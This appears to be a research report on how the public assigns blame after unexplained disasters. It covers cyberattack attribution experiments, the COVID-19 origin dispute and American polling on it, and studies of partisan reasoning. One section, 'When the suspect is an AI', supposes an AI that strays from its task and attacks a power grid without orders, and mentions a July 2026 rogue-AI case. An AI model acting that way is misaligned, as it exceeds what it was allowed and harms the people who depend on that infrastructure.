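People also seem to judge hacking more leniently than other attacks. In the poll that The National Interest reported, 42 per cent preferred offensive retaliation for SolarWinds, but more than two-thirds preferred it for a hypothetical physical attack, sponsored by Russia, that stole large amounts of personal data.

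### Why victims feel surer than onlookers

When a country suffers an attack that nobody claims, its people often feel sure who did it while foreigners remain doubtful. In 2007, Estonia's leaders blamed Russia for a wave of cyberattacks, but other countries were slower to do so. Victims may be surer because they have secret evidence. Pischedda and colleagues proposed that victims are also angrier than foreigners, and that anger makes people feel certain, look for someone to blame and ignore evidence that does not fit.

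They tested this on 402 American adults, using a terrorist bombing rather than a cyberattack because they thought it would make people angrier. Everyone read about an attack with hundreds of casualties. Intelligence agencies and the media suspected a fictional group, the Sons of Freedom. The researchers varied whether the attack hit the reader's own country or a foreign one, and whether the group claimed responsibility.

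When nobody had claimed the attack, 51 per cent of people who read that their own country was the victim were at least somewhat confident that the Sons of Freedom was responsible, compared with 34 per cent of those who read about a foreign country. Both groups saw the same evidence. The difference disappeared when the Sons of Freedom had claimed the attack. Across all versions, 33 per cent of people who read about their own country chose anger as the best description of how they felt, compared with 20 per cent of the others, who were more likely to be confused.

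Pischedda and colleagues estimated that anger accounted for a quarter of the effect, or about 4 of the 17 percentage points. That estimate is less reliable than the main result, because participants named the culprit before they described their feelings. Some may have become angry because they had decided who was guilty. Only about 100 people read each version, too few to measure the effect precisely. But an imaginary bombing is unlikely to make anyone as angry as a real one, so the gap after a real disaster could well be wider.

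### When the suspect is an AI

The usual methods would help investigators less if an AI had acted without orders. Comparing an attack with earlier ones works because human groups have habits. But millions of people may use the same AI model, so recognising its style would not single out one attacker. A newly trained model would have no earlier attacks to compare with.

Motive would also be a poorer guide to attribution if an AI carried out the attack. Pischedda and colleagues point out that a state that attacks to win a concession needs its victim to guess who is responsible, and Blagden argues that anonymity does not make cyberattacks impossible to deter. An AI that had strayed from its task, however, might attack without any demand to make of the victim. Even a confession would prove little, because anyone can instruct a language model to write one.

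Secret intelligence could still help, partly by ruling suspects out. If an agency had access to a rival state's hackers and found that the blackout had surprised them, that would be evidence against a foreign attack. But the developer would probably hold the best evidence that a rogue AI was responsible, as was the case in July 2026. It would then be asking the public to trust unpublished evidence, as intelligence agencies sometimes do, while also being a suspect.

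Leal and Musgrave's finding about independent experts seems the most likely to apply to AI disasters, because it concerns who assesses the evidence rather than who is accused. Endorsement by both parties would probably help too, though 5 or 6 points is a modest gain. AI experts may find it harder to appear independent, since many work or have worked for AI companies.

The findings about rivals apply less directly to an AI, which has a nationality only through its developer. People might demand less proof against a Chinese model than against a British one, but none of the experiments covered here tested that. If people did react this way, the developer's nationality could lead them to see a rogue AI's actions as a foreign attack, even though no government had ordered them.

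An unfamiliar culprit might also make an attack seem less serious. *Public Opinion and Cyberterrorism* reports an experiment in which people in the United States, Britain and Israel rated different cyberattacks, giving 21,238 observations. They tended not to call an attack "cyberterrorism" when the attacker was unknown. If they saw a rogue AI the same way, they might be less willing to accept the emergency powers that governments claim against terrorists.

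Victims would still be angry if the suspect were a machine. Pischedda and colleagues expect anger to produce certainty only when a plausible culprit is available, and the story they used included one. People who had spent two freezing days without power would have several to choose from, including the contractor, the developer and a hostile state, and their anger would make them more certain of whichever one they chose.

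## The dispute over where COVID-19 came from

The COVID-19 pandemic killed far more people than any cyberattack has. Countries have reported more than 7 million deaths, and the World Health Organization (WHO) estimates the true toll at 20 million or more. The virus, SARS-CoV-2, was first noticed in the Chinese city of Wuhan in December 2019, but nobody has yet proved where it came from. Americans have argued about its origin since early 2020, and pollsters have asked them about it repeatedly, so the polls are a rare record of how beliefs about an unexplained disaster change over several years.

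### What may have happened

There are three main explanations in public debate. The first is spillover, in which the virus passed naturally from animals to people, either directly from bats or through another species. The second is an accidental release, in which a researcher caught the virus while collecting samples in the wild or through a safety lapse in a laboratory. The third is a deliberate release, in which somebody spread the virus on purpose. The second explanation blames an accident, as some accounts of the power failure do. The third would be a foreign attack if the Chinese state did it.

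Whether scientists altered the virus is a separate question from how it reached the public. A laboratory could have accidentally leaked either an unaltered bat virus or an altered one. WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), by a group of outside scientists called SAGO, considered the possibility that researchers altered the virus and then let it escape through carelessness. Deliberate release was not among its four hypotheses. But someone who hears that a virus was "made in a lab" could easily think its makers wanted to use it.

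### The case for an animal origin

The best evidence for spillover comes from the Huanan Seafood Market in Wuhan, which sold live wild animals. Two studies published in *Science* in 2022 found that the homes of the earliest known patients clustered around the market, even those of patients with no known link to it. Michael Worobey, an evolutionary biologist who worked on the studies, put the chance of a coincidence at 1 in 10,000, according to Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026), an NPR report. A 2024 study in *Cell* found traces of the virus in the same corner of the market as genetic material from raccoon dogs and other animals that can catch it.

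Health Policy Watch's *The Case Against Fauci Was Never About the Origins of COVID-19* describes another argument, based on the virus's family tree. Early samples fall into two branches, which some researchers interpret as two separate jumps from animals to people. The virologist Angela Rasmussen argues that a laboratory leak would then require two infected workers to have crossed the Yangtze river from the laboratory to the same market without infecting anyone on the way.

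After a related virus, SARS, jumped from animals to people for a second time in 2003, Chinese authorities found it in 14 of the 18 animals they tested at a market in Guangdong province. But in Wuhan, officials removed the Huanan market's animals without testing them.

That missing test is the main weakness of the case, because nobody has found an animal that was infected before the first people were. The closest known relative of SARS-CoV-2 is a bat virus from Laos that shares 96.8 per cent of its genetic sequence. The two viruses still differ at nearly 1,000 of about 30,000 letters, too many for one to be the direct source of the other. Researchers later tested 1,941 animals of the wild species sold in Chinese markets and found no related virus. But only 95 were raccoon dogs, and most of the animals came from the wild rather than from the farms that supplied markets.

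The cluster of cases can also be interpreted in more than one way. Among 174 people who fell ill in December 2019, about 33 per cent of those with a known history had a link to the Huanan market, 23 per cent to another market and 45 per cent to no market. Doctors at first treated a link to the Huanan market as a reason to suspect the disease, which made such cases easier to find. An infected person could also have carried the virus into a crowded market. SAGO concluded that the market played a significant role in the early spread but may not have been where the virus first infected a human. Worobey's figure of 1 in 10,000 is therefore persuasive only if the known cases fairly represent all the early ones.

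### The case for a laboratory accident

The Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied bat coronaviruses, is in the city where the pandemic began. The institute did some of its work at the second-lowest of four biosafety levels, which critics and some of its collaborators later called inadequate. Its database of 22,000 wildlife samples went offline in autumn 2019, and some of its researchers reportedly fell ill at about the same time.

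The virus also has a furin cleavage site, a short stretch of its spike protein that helps it enter human cells. None of its closest known relatives has one. In 2018, researchers from the Wuhan institute, the University of North Carolina and EcoHealth Alliance, an American organisation, asked a Pentagon research agency to pay for work that included inserting such a site into a SARS-like virus. The agency refused, and nobody has shown that the researchers did the work anyway. The molecular biologist Alina Chan considers the resemblance between the proposed work and the virus important evidence, though she also thinks several natural explanations remain plausible.

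In April 2025, the Trump administration replaced government websites about COVID-19 with White House's *Lab Leak*, a web page that offers five arguments for a laboratory origin. They differ a good deal in strength:

- The virus has a biological characteristic "not found in nature". If this means the furin cleavage site, it is wrong. Similar sites are common in more distant coronaviruses, including some that cause colds.
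- All human cases stem from a single introduction. The researchers who see two branches dispute this, and one infected animal could have started a pandemic as easily as one infected scientist.
- Wuhan has China's leading SARS laboratory, with a history of risky experiments. The location is a real reason for suspicion, though it does not show that the laboratory had this virus.
- Researchers there were ill in autumn 2019. Coughs and fevers are common at that time of year, and China has not given WHO the staff's health records.
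- Evidence of a natural origin would have surfaced by now. This would be a better argument if outsiders had been free to look for it on Chinese wildlife farms.

Chinese scientists also reported finding no antibodies to the virus in samples from 32,484 people who gave blood in Wuhan before 2020. This makes a large outbreak in the autumn unlikely, although the tests could have missed a handful of infected researchers and their contacts. SAGO had no access to the original data behind this or any other study.

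The most serious objection to the laboratory account is that nobody has produced evidence that the Wuhan institute held a close ancestor of SARS-CoV-2. The nearest virus it is known to have held, RaTG13, is slightly more distant than the one from Laos. A spillover seems more likely on present evidence, because the data from the market are physical and specific, while the case for a leak rests on opportunity and suspicious behaviour. But the institute's records, which only China can release, could change that.

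### Deliberate release and an American origin

The case for deliberate release is much weaker. According to Mahoning Matters' *Do you trust what government says on COVID origins?*, American intelligence agencies agreed that the virus was not created as a bioweapon. SAGO found no scientific evidence favouring laboratory manipulation over natural mutation. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the American agencies, now firmly endorses the laboratory account, but its *Press Releases 2026* (2026) called the leak "unintentional".

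Chinese officials have responded to the White House page by claiming that the virus could have originated in the United States. The American agencies think it probably arose in Wuhan, and its closest known relatives live in bats in southern China and South-East Asia.

An older hypothesis, that imported frozen food carried the virus to Wuhan's markets, also places the origin abroad. Between July 2020 and July 2021, when infected people were handling food all over the world, Chinese inspectors took more than 55 million samples from the frozen food trade and found the virus in 1,455. Contamination was possible but very rare, and no evidence links it to the first cases. Researchers have also reported traces of the virus in sewage from Italy and Brazil in late 2019, but an independent laboratory could not verify the Italian results and the Brazilian ones still need confirmation. Even if confirmed,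 neither finding would be evidence that the virus came from the United States.

### Official positions in late 2026

WHO's first inquiry into the origin was a joint mission of Chinese scientists and foreign experts in Wuhan in early 2021. The team called a laboratory leak "extremely unlikely", a conclusion the Chinese government still cites. WHO then proposed a second phase that would include audits of Wuhan's laboratories, but China's deputy health minister rejected it as "impossible".

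WHO set up SAGO later that year. In its final report in June 2025, after 52 meetings, the group concluded that the evidence favoured spillover but that the origin would remain "inconclusive" without more data. Members from China, Russia and Cambodia asked not to be listed as authors, and another member resigned two weeks before publication. In *COVID's origins*, a commentary in *Nature*, 23 of the 27 original members repeated that most peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin. WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, was more cautious, saying in WHO (2025) that "all hypotheses must remain on the table".

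In January 2025, the CIA reached a different conclusion, that COVID-19 most likely came from a lab leak. CBS News' *CIA now says COVID most likely originated from a lab leak* reported that the agency had "low confidence" in this judgement, meaning that the evidence was deficient, inconclusive or contradictory. The CIA had no new intelligence. The Biden administration had asked it to review the existing material again, and the Trump administration published the result.

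| Body | Position | Stated certainty |
|---|---|---|
| SAGO, June 2025 | Spillover is the best supported hypothesis | Inconclusive |
| CIA, January 2025 | A research-related origin is more likely | Low confidence |
| Department of Energy, 2023 | A laboratory leak is more likely | Low confidence |
| FBI, 2023 | A laboratory leak is more likely | Moderate confidence |
| White House, April 2025 | A laboratory leak is the "true origin" | Treated as settled |
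| ODNI, June 2026 | An unintentional laboratory leak | Treated as settled |
| Chinese government | A leak is extremely unlikely; the virus may be American | Firm about the leak |

The White House is much more certain than the agencies that advise it. Its press secretary called a laboratory leak "the confirmable truth", but *Trump Administration Incorrectly Claims Certainty About Origin of Coronavirus* (2025) found that claim unwarranted. The White House's web page on the lab leak drew on a 2024 report by a House of Representatives subcommittee. Several members of the subcommittee said that its investigation had not found the origin and that both explanations were still plausible, according to Public Health Communications Collaborative's *Vaccine opponents cheer White House’s COVID-19 lab leak site*.

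In June 2026, ODNI released nearly 400 pages of records. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe* describes the most important of them, a May 2020 report by the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory. Livermore's analysts judged that the Wuhan institute had everything needed for an accidental release of an altered virus. They gave "equal weight" to three scenarios: natural emergence, the escape of a natural virus from a laboratory, and the escape of an altered one. Read as equal probabilities, these weights make a laboratory accident twice as likely as a natural origin, but only because the analysts split laboratory accidents into two scenarios. If they had also split natural emergence into two, direct from bats and through another animal, equal weights would have made a laboratory accident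 and a natural origin equally likely.

A CIA officer, James Erdman, had testified a month earlier that between 2021 and 2023 the agency's analysts repeatedly favoured a laboratory leak and that managers altered or buried their findings. The CIA called the testimony "dishonest political theater", and Erdman acknowledged finding no explicit evidence of a coordinated cover-up. The dispute over the files has continued. In November, a retired officer who had helped review the intelligence rejected ODNI's claim that it could release no more, arguing that the reports had still been readable after officials removed the secret parts (Kamb, 2026, *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records*).

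Virologists who study the origins of pandemics are much less divided than the intelligence agencies, and those NPR consulted described "overwhelming evidence" for an animal origin. They have a stake in the answer, because proof that a laboratory caused the pandemic would bring restrictions on their field, but they have published their analyses of the market for others to check. Some scientists dissent, including Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist who has long criticised safety at the Wuhan institute, and Jesse Bloom, a virologist who wants investigators to keep an open mind.

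### What Americans believe

Most Americans who have an opinion favour the laboratory account. The table lists polls that reported results for both parties. The results of Pew's March 2020 poll and the Politico-Harvard poll come from the Washington Examiner's *Majority of Democrats believe COVID-19 originated in Wuhan lab*. Most of the later figures come from Morning Consult's *As Debate Over COVID-19 Origins Heats Up Again* and YouGov (2023).

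| Date and pollster | What respondents believed | Republicans | Democrats | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2020, Pew | Someone made the virus in a laboratory, intentionally or by accident | 38% | 21% | 17 points |
| March 2020, Pew | Someone developed it intentionally | 30% | 16% | 14 points |
| Late June 2021, Politico-Harvard | It came from a Wuhan laboratory rather than an infected animal | 59% | 52% | 7 points |
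| 24–26 February 2023, Morning Consult | It leaked from a Wuhan laboratory | about 67% | 32% | about 35 points |
| 4–7 March 2023, Economist/YouGov | It is "definitely or probably true" that it originated in a laboratory in China | 85% | 53% | 32 points |
| 4–7 March 2023, Economist/YouGov | Its release was "definitely or probably" on purpose | about 67% | 35% | about 32 points |
| 23–26 May 2025, Economist/YouGov | It definitely or probably originated in a laboratory in China | 81% | 40% | 41 points |

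The most puzzling difference is between the Politico-Harvard gap of 7 points and the Morning Consult gap of about 35. This may be partly because Morning Consult counted people who did not know or had no opinion, including about 29 per cent of Democrats. If the pollster had pressed them to choose, many might have picked the laboratory, and the Democratic figure could have approached the 52 per cent that Politico-Harvard found. But pressing undecided Republicans would have raised their figure too, and Politico-Harvard's figure for Republicans was lower than Morning Consult's.

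The two polls from early 2023, taken about a week apart, help to separate the effects of wording and timing. In Morning Consult's poll, 44 per cent chose the laboratory, compared with 66 per cent in YouGov's. YouGov asked whether a single statement was true, and someone who thinks two explanations are plausible can call either "probably true". Between the two polls, news broke that the Department of Energy favoured a leak, but YouGov noted that similar shares had believed in a laboratory origin before then. Wording therefore seems to have changed the overall level of belief a great deal but hardly changed the gap between the parties, which was 32 points in one poll and about 35 in the other.

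Timing and chance are therefore the likelier reasons for the narrow gap in 2021. The Politico-Harvard poll had 1,009 respondents. If about 300 supporters of each party took part, the margin of error on the gap would be about 8 points, so the true gap could have been between zero and 15 points. Even 15 points is less than half the gap in 2023, so the parties probably were closer in the summer of 2021. That was a few weeks after President Biden, a Democrat, ordered the intelligence agencies to look into the origin again. By early 2023, House Republicans were running their own investigation and requesting testimony from Biden's officials.

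### Polarised about what?

In March 2023, most Republicans and most Democrats thought it at least probable that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, although people often describe the two parties as holding opposite beliefs about its origin. The majority was large among Republicans and small among Democrats, with a gap of 32 percentage points between them.

Both parties also seem to have moved towards the laboratory account in the first years of the pandemic. In YouGov's polls, the share of all Americans who accepted a laboratory origin rose from 54 per cent in May 2020 to 59 per cent a year later and 66 per cent in March 2023. Pew's poll of March 2020, in which more than half of Democrats thought that the virus had arisen naturally, is a less reliable baseline. YouGov found its 54 per cent only two months later, so much of the apparent change since Pew's poll could come from differences in wording.

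Republicans and Democrats disagreed more fundamentally about whether somebody had released the virus on purpose. About two-thirds of Republicans thought so, and only one in five thought not. Among Democrats, 35 per cent thought the release was deliberate and 49 per cent thought it was not. The partisan gap was no wider than on the laboratory question in the same poll, but on that question the larger group in each party had given the same answer. Many Republicans saw the pandemic as an attack, while Democrats who accepted a laboratory origin more often saw it as an accident.

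By May 2025, the usual description had become more accurate because the gap between the parties had widened. The share of Republicans accepting a laboratory origin had fallen from 85 to 81 per cent, a change small enough to be chance, while the share of Democrats had fallen from 53 to 40 per cent. Only 17 per cent of all Americans called a laboratory origin definitely or probably false, and a quarter were unsure. Many of the Democrats who stopped accepting the claim must therefore have become unsure rather than concluded it was false.

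Public opinion therefore differs greatly from that of virologists. In Morning Consult's poll, only about a quarter of Americans chose natural transmission (39 per cent of Democrats and 14 per cent of Republicans). The FBI and, since 2025, the CIA have favoured a laboratory accident as the explanation. Deliberate release has no comparable support, yet a third of Democrats and most Republicans believed it happened.

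### Leaders, dismissals and missing evidence

President Trump promoted the theory that the virus came from a laboratory from early in the pandemic, and conservative news outlets repeated it. Robert Blendon, who designed the Politico-Harvard poll, had therefore expected Democrats to reject it. He thought Biden's order to the intelligence agencies had signaled to Democrats "that there might be something there". Anthony Fauci, then the government's leading infectious disease specialist, had also begun to call for further investigation, and Democrats trusted both men.

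The drop by 2025 in the share of Democrats who believed the laboratory account is harder to explain by evidence. Four months before the poll, the CIA had moved towards that account after a review ordered by Biden's officials. If the CIA's assessment had mattered most to Democrats, more of them should have believed the account, not fewer. But Trump had returned to office, and a month before the poll his White House had published a web page that used the laboratory account to attack Fauci and the Biden administration. Two polls are not enough to show that Democrats were reacting to who was promoting the account, but Leal and Musgrave's experiment on cyberattacks suggested a similar reaction to Trump. Some of the drop may also have been partisan cheerleading, in which people give the answer that supports their party rather than the one they believe.

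Party loyalty did not make most Republicans trust the government's account of the origin. In the same 2025 poll, 60 per cent had little or no trust in it, although a Republican administration was telling them what most of them already believed. They may have been thinking of earlier officials.

Those earlier officials had given people reasons for distrust. In 2020, prominent scientists and major news organisations called the laboratory account a conspiracy theory, and Facebook and YouTube removed posts that promoted it. On 17 April, Fauci cited a new scientific paper at the White House as evidence that the virus had jumped from animals. According to the Washington Examiner's *Five years ago*, the scientists who wrote it were still telling one another that day that a laboratory origin was possible. Their messages became public only years later.

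Fauci's diary, which Republican senator Rand Paul released in July 2026, records similar doubts. On 1 February 2020, after a call with leading scientists, Fauci wrote that "there was not total agreement" about the origin. *Featured Files* (2026), from Paul's office, presents this entry as proof that Fauci publicly dismissed a theory he privately took seriously. But Michigan Public's *Rand Paul released Fauci's pandemic-era 'diary.'* (2026) quotes a later entry in which he was "almost certain" of a natural origin while keeping an open mind about a leak. The two entries are consistent with scientists changing their minds as they learned more. Fauci and his colleagues could have avoided much of the later suspicion by expressing this remaining doubt in public.

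The early dismissals did not stop people from believing in a laboratory origin. YouGov found that a majority believed in one in May 2020, when the dismissals were at their height. It is less certain whether the dismissals made people more suspicious, because belief rose by 12 points over the next three years while circumstantial evidence also accumulated.

China's conduct gave people another reason for suspicion. On 3 January 2020, its National Health Commission ordered laboratories to hand over or destroy early samples of the virus. Police detained Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan who had warned colleagues about the disease, and forced him to sign a confession. Chinese scientists took samples from at least 100 people who had fallen ill in December 2019, but researchers abroad have received only about 20 genetic sequences. Data collected at the Huanan market in January 2020 became available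 in 2023. WHO has asked for 508 sequences from early patients but has not received them.

This secrecy does little to show what China is hiding, because a government would have reason to conceal either a laboratory accident or a failure to control the sale of wild animals after SARS. China has withheld records from the wildlife farms as well as from the laboratories, so its obstruction has weakened the case for spillover too. The United States and Germany have also kept back material that WHO is waiting for. Still, many people understandably take China's secrecy as a sign of guilt, and in 2023 only about one American in six trusted the Chinese government to be honest about the origin.

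### From the origin to demands

People who believe COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory disagree about who is to blame. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, responded to the CIA's assessment by calling for the United States to "make China pay for unleashing a plague on the world". "Unleashing" could describe an attack as well as an accident, although the CIA had not suggested an attack.

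The White House page directs most of its criticism at Americans. It accuses Fauci of promoting a false account, EcoHealth Alliance of using public money for dangerous research in Wuhan, and the National Institutes of Health of failing to supervise that research. In *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, ODNI went further and accused Fauci of manipulating intelligence assessments. U.S. Right to Know, which has sued the government for records about the origin, found that the documents supported much less than this. They showed that Fauci had briefed officials and that in 2021, because of his conflict of interest, officials decided not to ask him to review an assessment.

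The accusation depends on a grant of about $600,000 over six years, which the American government gave to the Wuhan institute through EcoHealth. Scientists disagree about whether the grant paid for gain-of-function research, experiments that make a virus more infectious or more dangerous. Ebright thinks it "unequivocally" did. Chan takes the possibility of a leak just as seriously, but thinks it did not, because the researchers had no good reason to expect their tests to make the viruses spread more easily. No investigation has connected the grant to SARS-CoV-2.

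These accusations have still had consequences. The government suspended EcoHealth's funding and began proceedings to bar it from receiving more. In July 2026, Fauci appeared before a Senate committee and declined more than 100 times to answer questions, using his constitutional right not to incriminate himself. The hearing dealt largely with masks, lockdowns and vaccines, and made no progress on the origin of the virus. A week later, the committee voted along party lines to hold him in contempt and refer him for prosecution.

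The case for limiting risky virus research does not depend on COVID-19 having come from a laboratory. The American government stopped funding some gain-of-function experiments in 2014, five years before the pandemic, after more than 300 scientists had called for a pause. It lifted the ban in 2017 under a review system that several investigations have since found inadequate. Bloom, who considers the origin unresolved, wants governments to reduce the risk of both laboratory accidents and spillovers from animals. Someone certain of either origin could support both aims.

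The dispute may also have damaged trust in health agencies, but its effect is hard to separate from other causes of distrust. In a poll that Axios published in March 2025, 86 per cent of Democrats and 42 per cent of Republicans trusted the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Nearly three-quarters of Democrats trusted Fauci, compared with about one in ten Republicans. More than half of all respondents also thought that health officials had lied about how well vaccines and masks worked, which would be reason enough to distrust them whatever people believed about the virus's origin.

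Supporters of both parties wanted an investigation. In 2021, almost two-thirds of each party's supporters called one extremely or very important, and in 2023 nearly three-quarters of Americans supported an American inquiry, while 11 per cent opposed it. In December 2025, Congress passed a law requiring the intelligence agencies to review and release more of their records. *Open the Files* (Harrison and Sachs, 2026) calls for an independent inquiry with the power to compel testimony, separate from the agencies whose conduct is in question.

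Americans trusted the existing investigators much less. When House Republicans began their inquiry in 2023, only 35 per cent of the public were at least somewhat confident that it would identify the origin accurately. Only 27 per cent trusted Republicans in Congress to handle such an investigation, and 40 per cent trusted Democrats. A larger share, 55 per cent, trusted WHO to be honest about the origin, but WHO had no power to make China open its laboratories or farms.

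## How party loyalty shapes beliefs about causes, and where the parties stand on AI

Fewer Democrats accepted a laboratory origin for COVID-19 in 2025 than in 2023, but polls alone don't show why. Voters may copy a leader, shift blame away from their own party, distrust the source of the news for good reasons, or give pollsters an answer they only half believe. Political scientists have tested all four explanations, mostly on subjects such as the economy, war and the pandemic. Their results are the best available guide to how voters might react to a disaster involving AI.

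### Following a party leader

In early 2010, Denmark's centre-right government did not describe the country's growing budget deficit as a problem. On 18 May it proposed spending cuts and began to treat the deficit as the economy's main problem. A survey questioned the same people twice before this change and three times after it. Bisgaard (2016), in *Perceiving the Unobservable*, reports that supporters of the governing parties at first worried less about the deficit than opposition supporters did, but became about as worried after the government changed its line.

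Other news could have alarmed them that spring, so Bisgaard and Rune Slothuus also ran an experiment. They showed 417 Danes randomly chosen statements from different parties and found the same pattern. A centre-left coalition had taken office by then, so the effect did not depend on which side governed. In Denmark, a leader's signal brought the two sides together, though people usually accuse party leaders of dividing the public. Leaders could do the same after the invented power failure if both parties accepted the engineers' findings.

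A party leader's influence on voters would be more worrying if it stopped them from listening to anyone else. MIT Sloan's *Americans are more receptive to counter-partisan messages than previously thought* (2023) describes a test of this by Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand, with more than 5,000 people who had voted for Donald Trump or Joe Biden. Each person gave an opinion on five of 24 policy issues after reading their leader's position, an argument against it, both, or neither. For example, some Trump voters read that he supported waterboarding terrorism suspects, and some read that the CIA had found such methods rarely produced reliable intelligence.

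Participants in Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) moved towards their party leader's position when they learned it, and towards the opposing argument when they read it. The argument moved them by a similar amount whether or not they knew that their leader disagreed. Rand and Tappin explain in MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Have we become too partisan to be swayed* that they had expected a leader's endorsement to make people less receptive to opposing arguments. Brailey and Kelly (2024), in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, reran the analysis with additional checks and confirmed the result.

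These voters could judge the arguments for themselves, so a leader's word would probably count for more in a technical dispute about who or what opened the breakers. The experiment also left out the talking points that partisan media normally use to support a leader. After a real disaster, people would hear those within hours, perhaps before investigators had published anything.

### Agreeing on the facts and disputing the blame

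People who accept unwelcome news can still defend their party by changing whom they hold responsible. Political scientists call this selective attribution, crediting one's own party for good outcomes and blaming the other party for bad ones.

Gaines, Kuklinski and colleagues (2007), in *Same facts, different interpretations*, questioned the same Americans repeatedly as conditions in the Iraq war changed. Most held similar and fairly accurate beliefs about the facts, whichever party they supported. But they interpreted those facts in ways that suited their party, and their opinions of how the government was handling the war depended on these interpretations. Better-informed people were more effective at using interpretations to defend their existing views. Publishing more facts about an AI disaster might therefore do little to reduce disagreement about whether the government had handled it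 well.

Surveys from Britain's financial crisis show a similar pattern in a much larger body of data. Labour was in power during the run on the bank Northern Rock in September 2007. In monthly surveys from 2004 to 2010, Labour supporters were at first more positive about the economy than Conservatives, but the two groups came to agree that it had got worse as it collapsed. Over the same period, Conservatives became more likely to name the British government as the main influence on the economy, while Labour supporters became less likely to. Bisgaard (2015) calls this a hydraulic model of bias, because the pressure that reduces disagreement about the state of the economy increases disagreement about who is responsible for it.

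In the United States, people also divided by party over blame within weeks of the first COVID-19 deaths. Researchers surveyed about 600 Americans every Sunday from 8 March to 12 April 2020. Democrats and Republicans made similar guesses about the number of cases, and both became more alarmed, by nearly one point on a five-point scale. They also began avoiding physical contact and buying masks at about the same time. But the average blame Democrats assigned to President Trump rose by about 0.8 points on a four-point scale, compared with about 0.3 among Republicans. The parties hardly diverged over blaming bad luck, nature or government agencies, and only slightly over blaming China.

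Party leaders were blaming one another in those weeks, so voters may simply have repeated what they heard. The researchers ran three experiments to test whether facts alone could divide people. Participants read either encouraging or discouraging facts about cases, deaths, testing and treatments, none of which mentioned a politician. In the second experiment, which 2,504 people completed shortly before the 2020 election, supporters of both parties changed their view of how well the country was doing by about 17 per cent of the scale. But Republicans who read the good news held Trump more responsible than those who read the bad news, by 10 per cent of the scale, while Democrats who read the good news held him less responsible, by 6 per cent.

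The pattern reversed in the third experiment, run in December 2021 when Biden was president. Good news made Democrats give the president more of the credit and Republicans give him less. The effects were smaller, at about 3 and 4 per cent of the scale. This reversal suggests that voters' judgements of a disaster would depend heavily on which party held the presidency, and less on any lasting difference in how the parties think about technology.

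### Party loyalty or honest expectation

Most scholars explain selective attribution by motivated reasoning, in which people avoid blaming their party because the conclusion would be unpleasant. The researchers who studied the pandemic proposed an explanation based on beliefs about competence instead. Someone who thinks a president is competent has reason to credit the president with successes and blame failures on others, while someone who thinks the president is incompetent has reason to do the opposite. Both are reasoning sensibly from what they already believe, and neither has to be protecting a party.

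To compare the explanations, the researchers measured how strongly participants identified with a party and how competent they thought the president was. Opinions of Trump's competence strongly predicted how people used the news. After controlling for party identity, the effect of good news on a 0-to-1 responsibility scale differed by 0.22 between people with the lowest and highest opinions of his competence. After controlling for those opinions, party identity made about a fifth as much difference, too little to distinguish from chance. The same was true under Biden.

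In the third experiment, the researchers also told some participants they would have to justify their answers. This warning has weakened the influence of party in other studies, because it encourages people to be accurate. It made no difference here, which is hard to explain if people were interpreting the facts to suit their party.

Similarly, in a 1998 survey, 67 per cent of Republicans approved of how President Clinton, a Democrat, was handling the economy. Republicans who thought the economy was doing well tended to give him credit for it, even though this did not help their party.

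Bisgaard found evidence for motivated reasoning in an experiment with 1,310 Americans. Some read that the economy was doing well under President Obama and others that it was doing badly. They then rated arguments about whether he was responsible, including one that a president can easily raise or cut government spending. Democrats rated this argument higher if they had read that the economy was doing well, and Republicans if they had read that it was doing badly. The president's power over spending was the same in both cases, so a consistent person should have given the argument the same rating. But people also tend to find an argument stronger if they already believe its conclusion, so their existing beliefs about Obama's competence could also explain the difference.

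On the pandemic, the evidence favours beliefs about competence as the explanation, but it does not rule out party loyalty, which may have shaped those beliefs years earlier. Under Trump, party identity and opinions of his competence had a correlation of 0.75, where 1 would be a perfect match.

### How one announcement can divide honest people

People who start with the same belief and reason correctly can still disagree after hearing an announcement if they trust it to different degrees. Suppose two groups both think there is a 50 per cent chance that a rogue AI caused the power failure. If a government agency then says that a rogue AI did cause it, the group that trusts the agency more can become more confident of this than the other group.

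The first group trusts the agency and thinks it would endorse the account 90 per cent of the time if the account were true and 10 per cent if it were false. If a rogue AI were responsible for 50 of 100 such disasters, the agency would endorse the account in 45 of the 50 true cases and 5 of the 50 false ones. So 45 of its 50 endorsements would be correct, and the first group should now be 90 per cent sure.

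The second group thinks the agency would blame an AI almost regardless of the facts, perhaps to hide its failure to inspect the grid. It puts the chance of an endorsement at 90 per cent if the account is true and 80 per cent if it is false. The agency would endorse the account in 45 of 50 true cases and 40 of 50 false ones. Since 45 out of 85 is 53 per cent, an endorsement should barely change the second group's mind.

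An endorsement can even make people less sure. Suppose the second group also believes that the agency often covers up real losses of control to protect AI companies, and so would endorse a true account only 50 per cent of the time. The group would then expect 25 correct endorsements and 40 false ones, and its belief should fall to 38 per cent. The two groups would end up 52 points apart after hearing the same announcement, even though they agreed beforehand.

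Repeating the announcement would do little to narrow the gap between the two groups' beliefs. If the second group kept its 90 and 80 per cent estimates, it would need 19 independent endorsements of that quality to become as sure as the first group was after one.

A body that both groups trusted would do more to narrow the gap. Suppose it would endorse the account 80 per cent of the time if the account were true and 20 per cent of the time if it were false. Its endorsement would raise confidence in the account from 90 to 97 per cent in the first group and from 38 to 71 per cent in the most suspicious group, halving the gap between them.

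Real voters don't make these calculations, and their estimates of an agency's honesty may be badly wrong. A Republican who distrusts every agency under a Democratic president but trusts the same staff a year later under a Republican is probably not responding to evidence about the staff. But if polls show that the parties moved apart after an official finding, that alone does not prove that either side was reasoning in bad faith.

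### Answers that people only half believe

Part of a partisan gap may exist only in the answers people give to pollsters. In the clearest case, researchers showed people photographs of the crowds at Barack Obama's inauguration and at Trump's in 2017, and asked which crowd was larger. About 15 per cent of Republicans chose Trump's, which was obviously smaller, compared with 4 per cent of Democrats. Most of the difference was probably expressive responding, or answering to show support for a party rather than to report a belief, because the correct answer was visible in the photographs.

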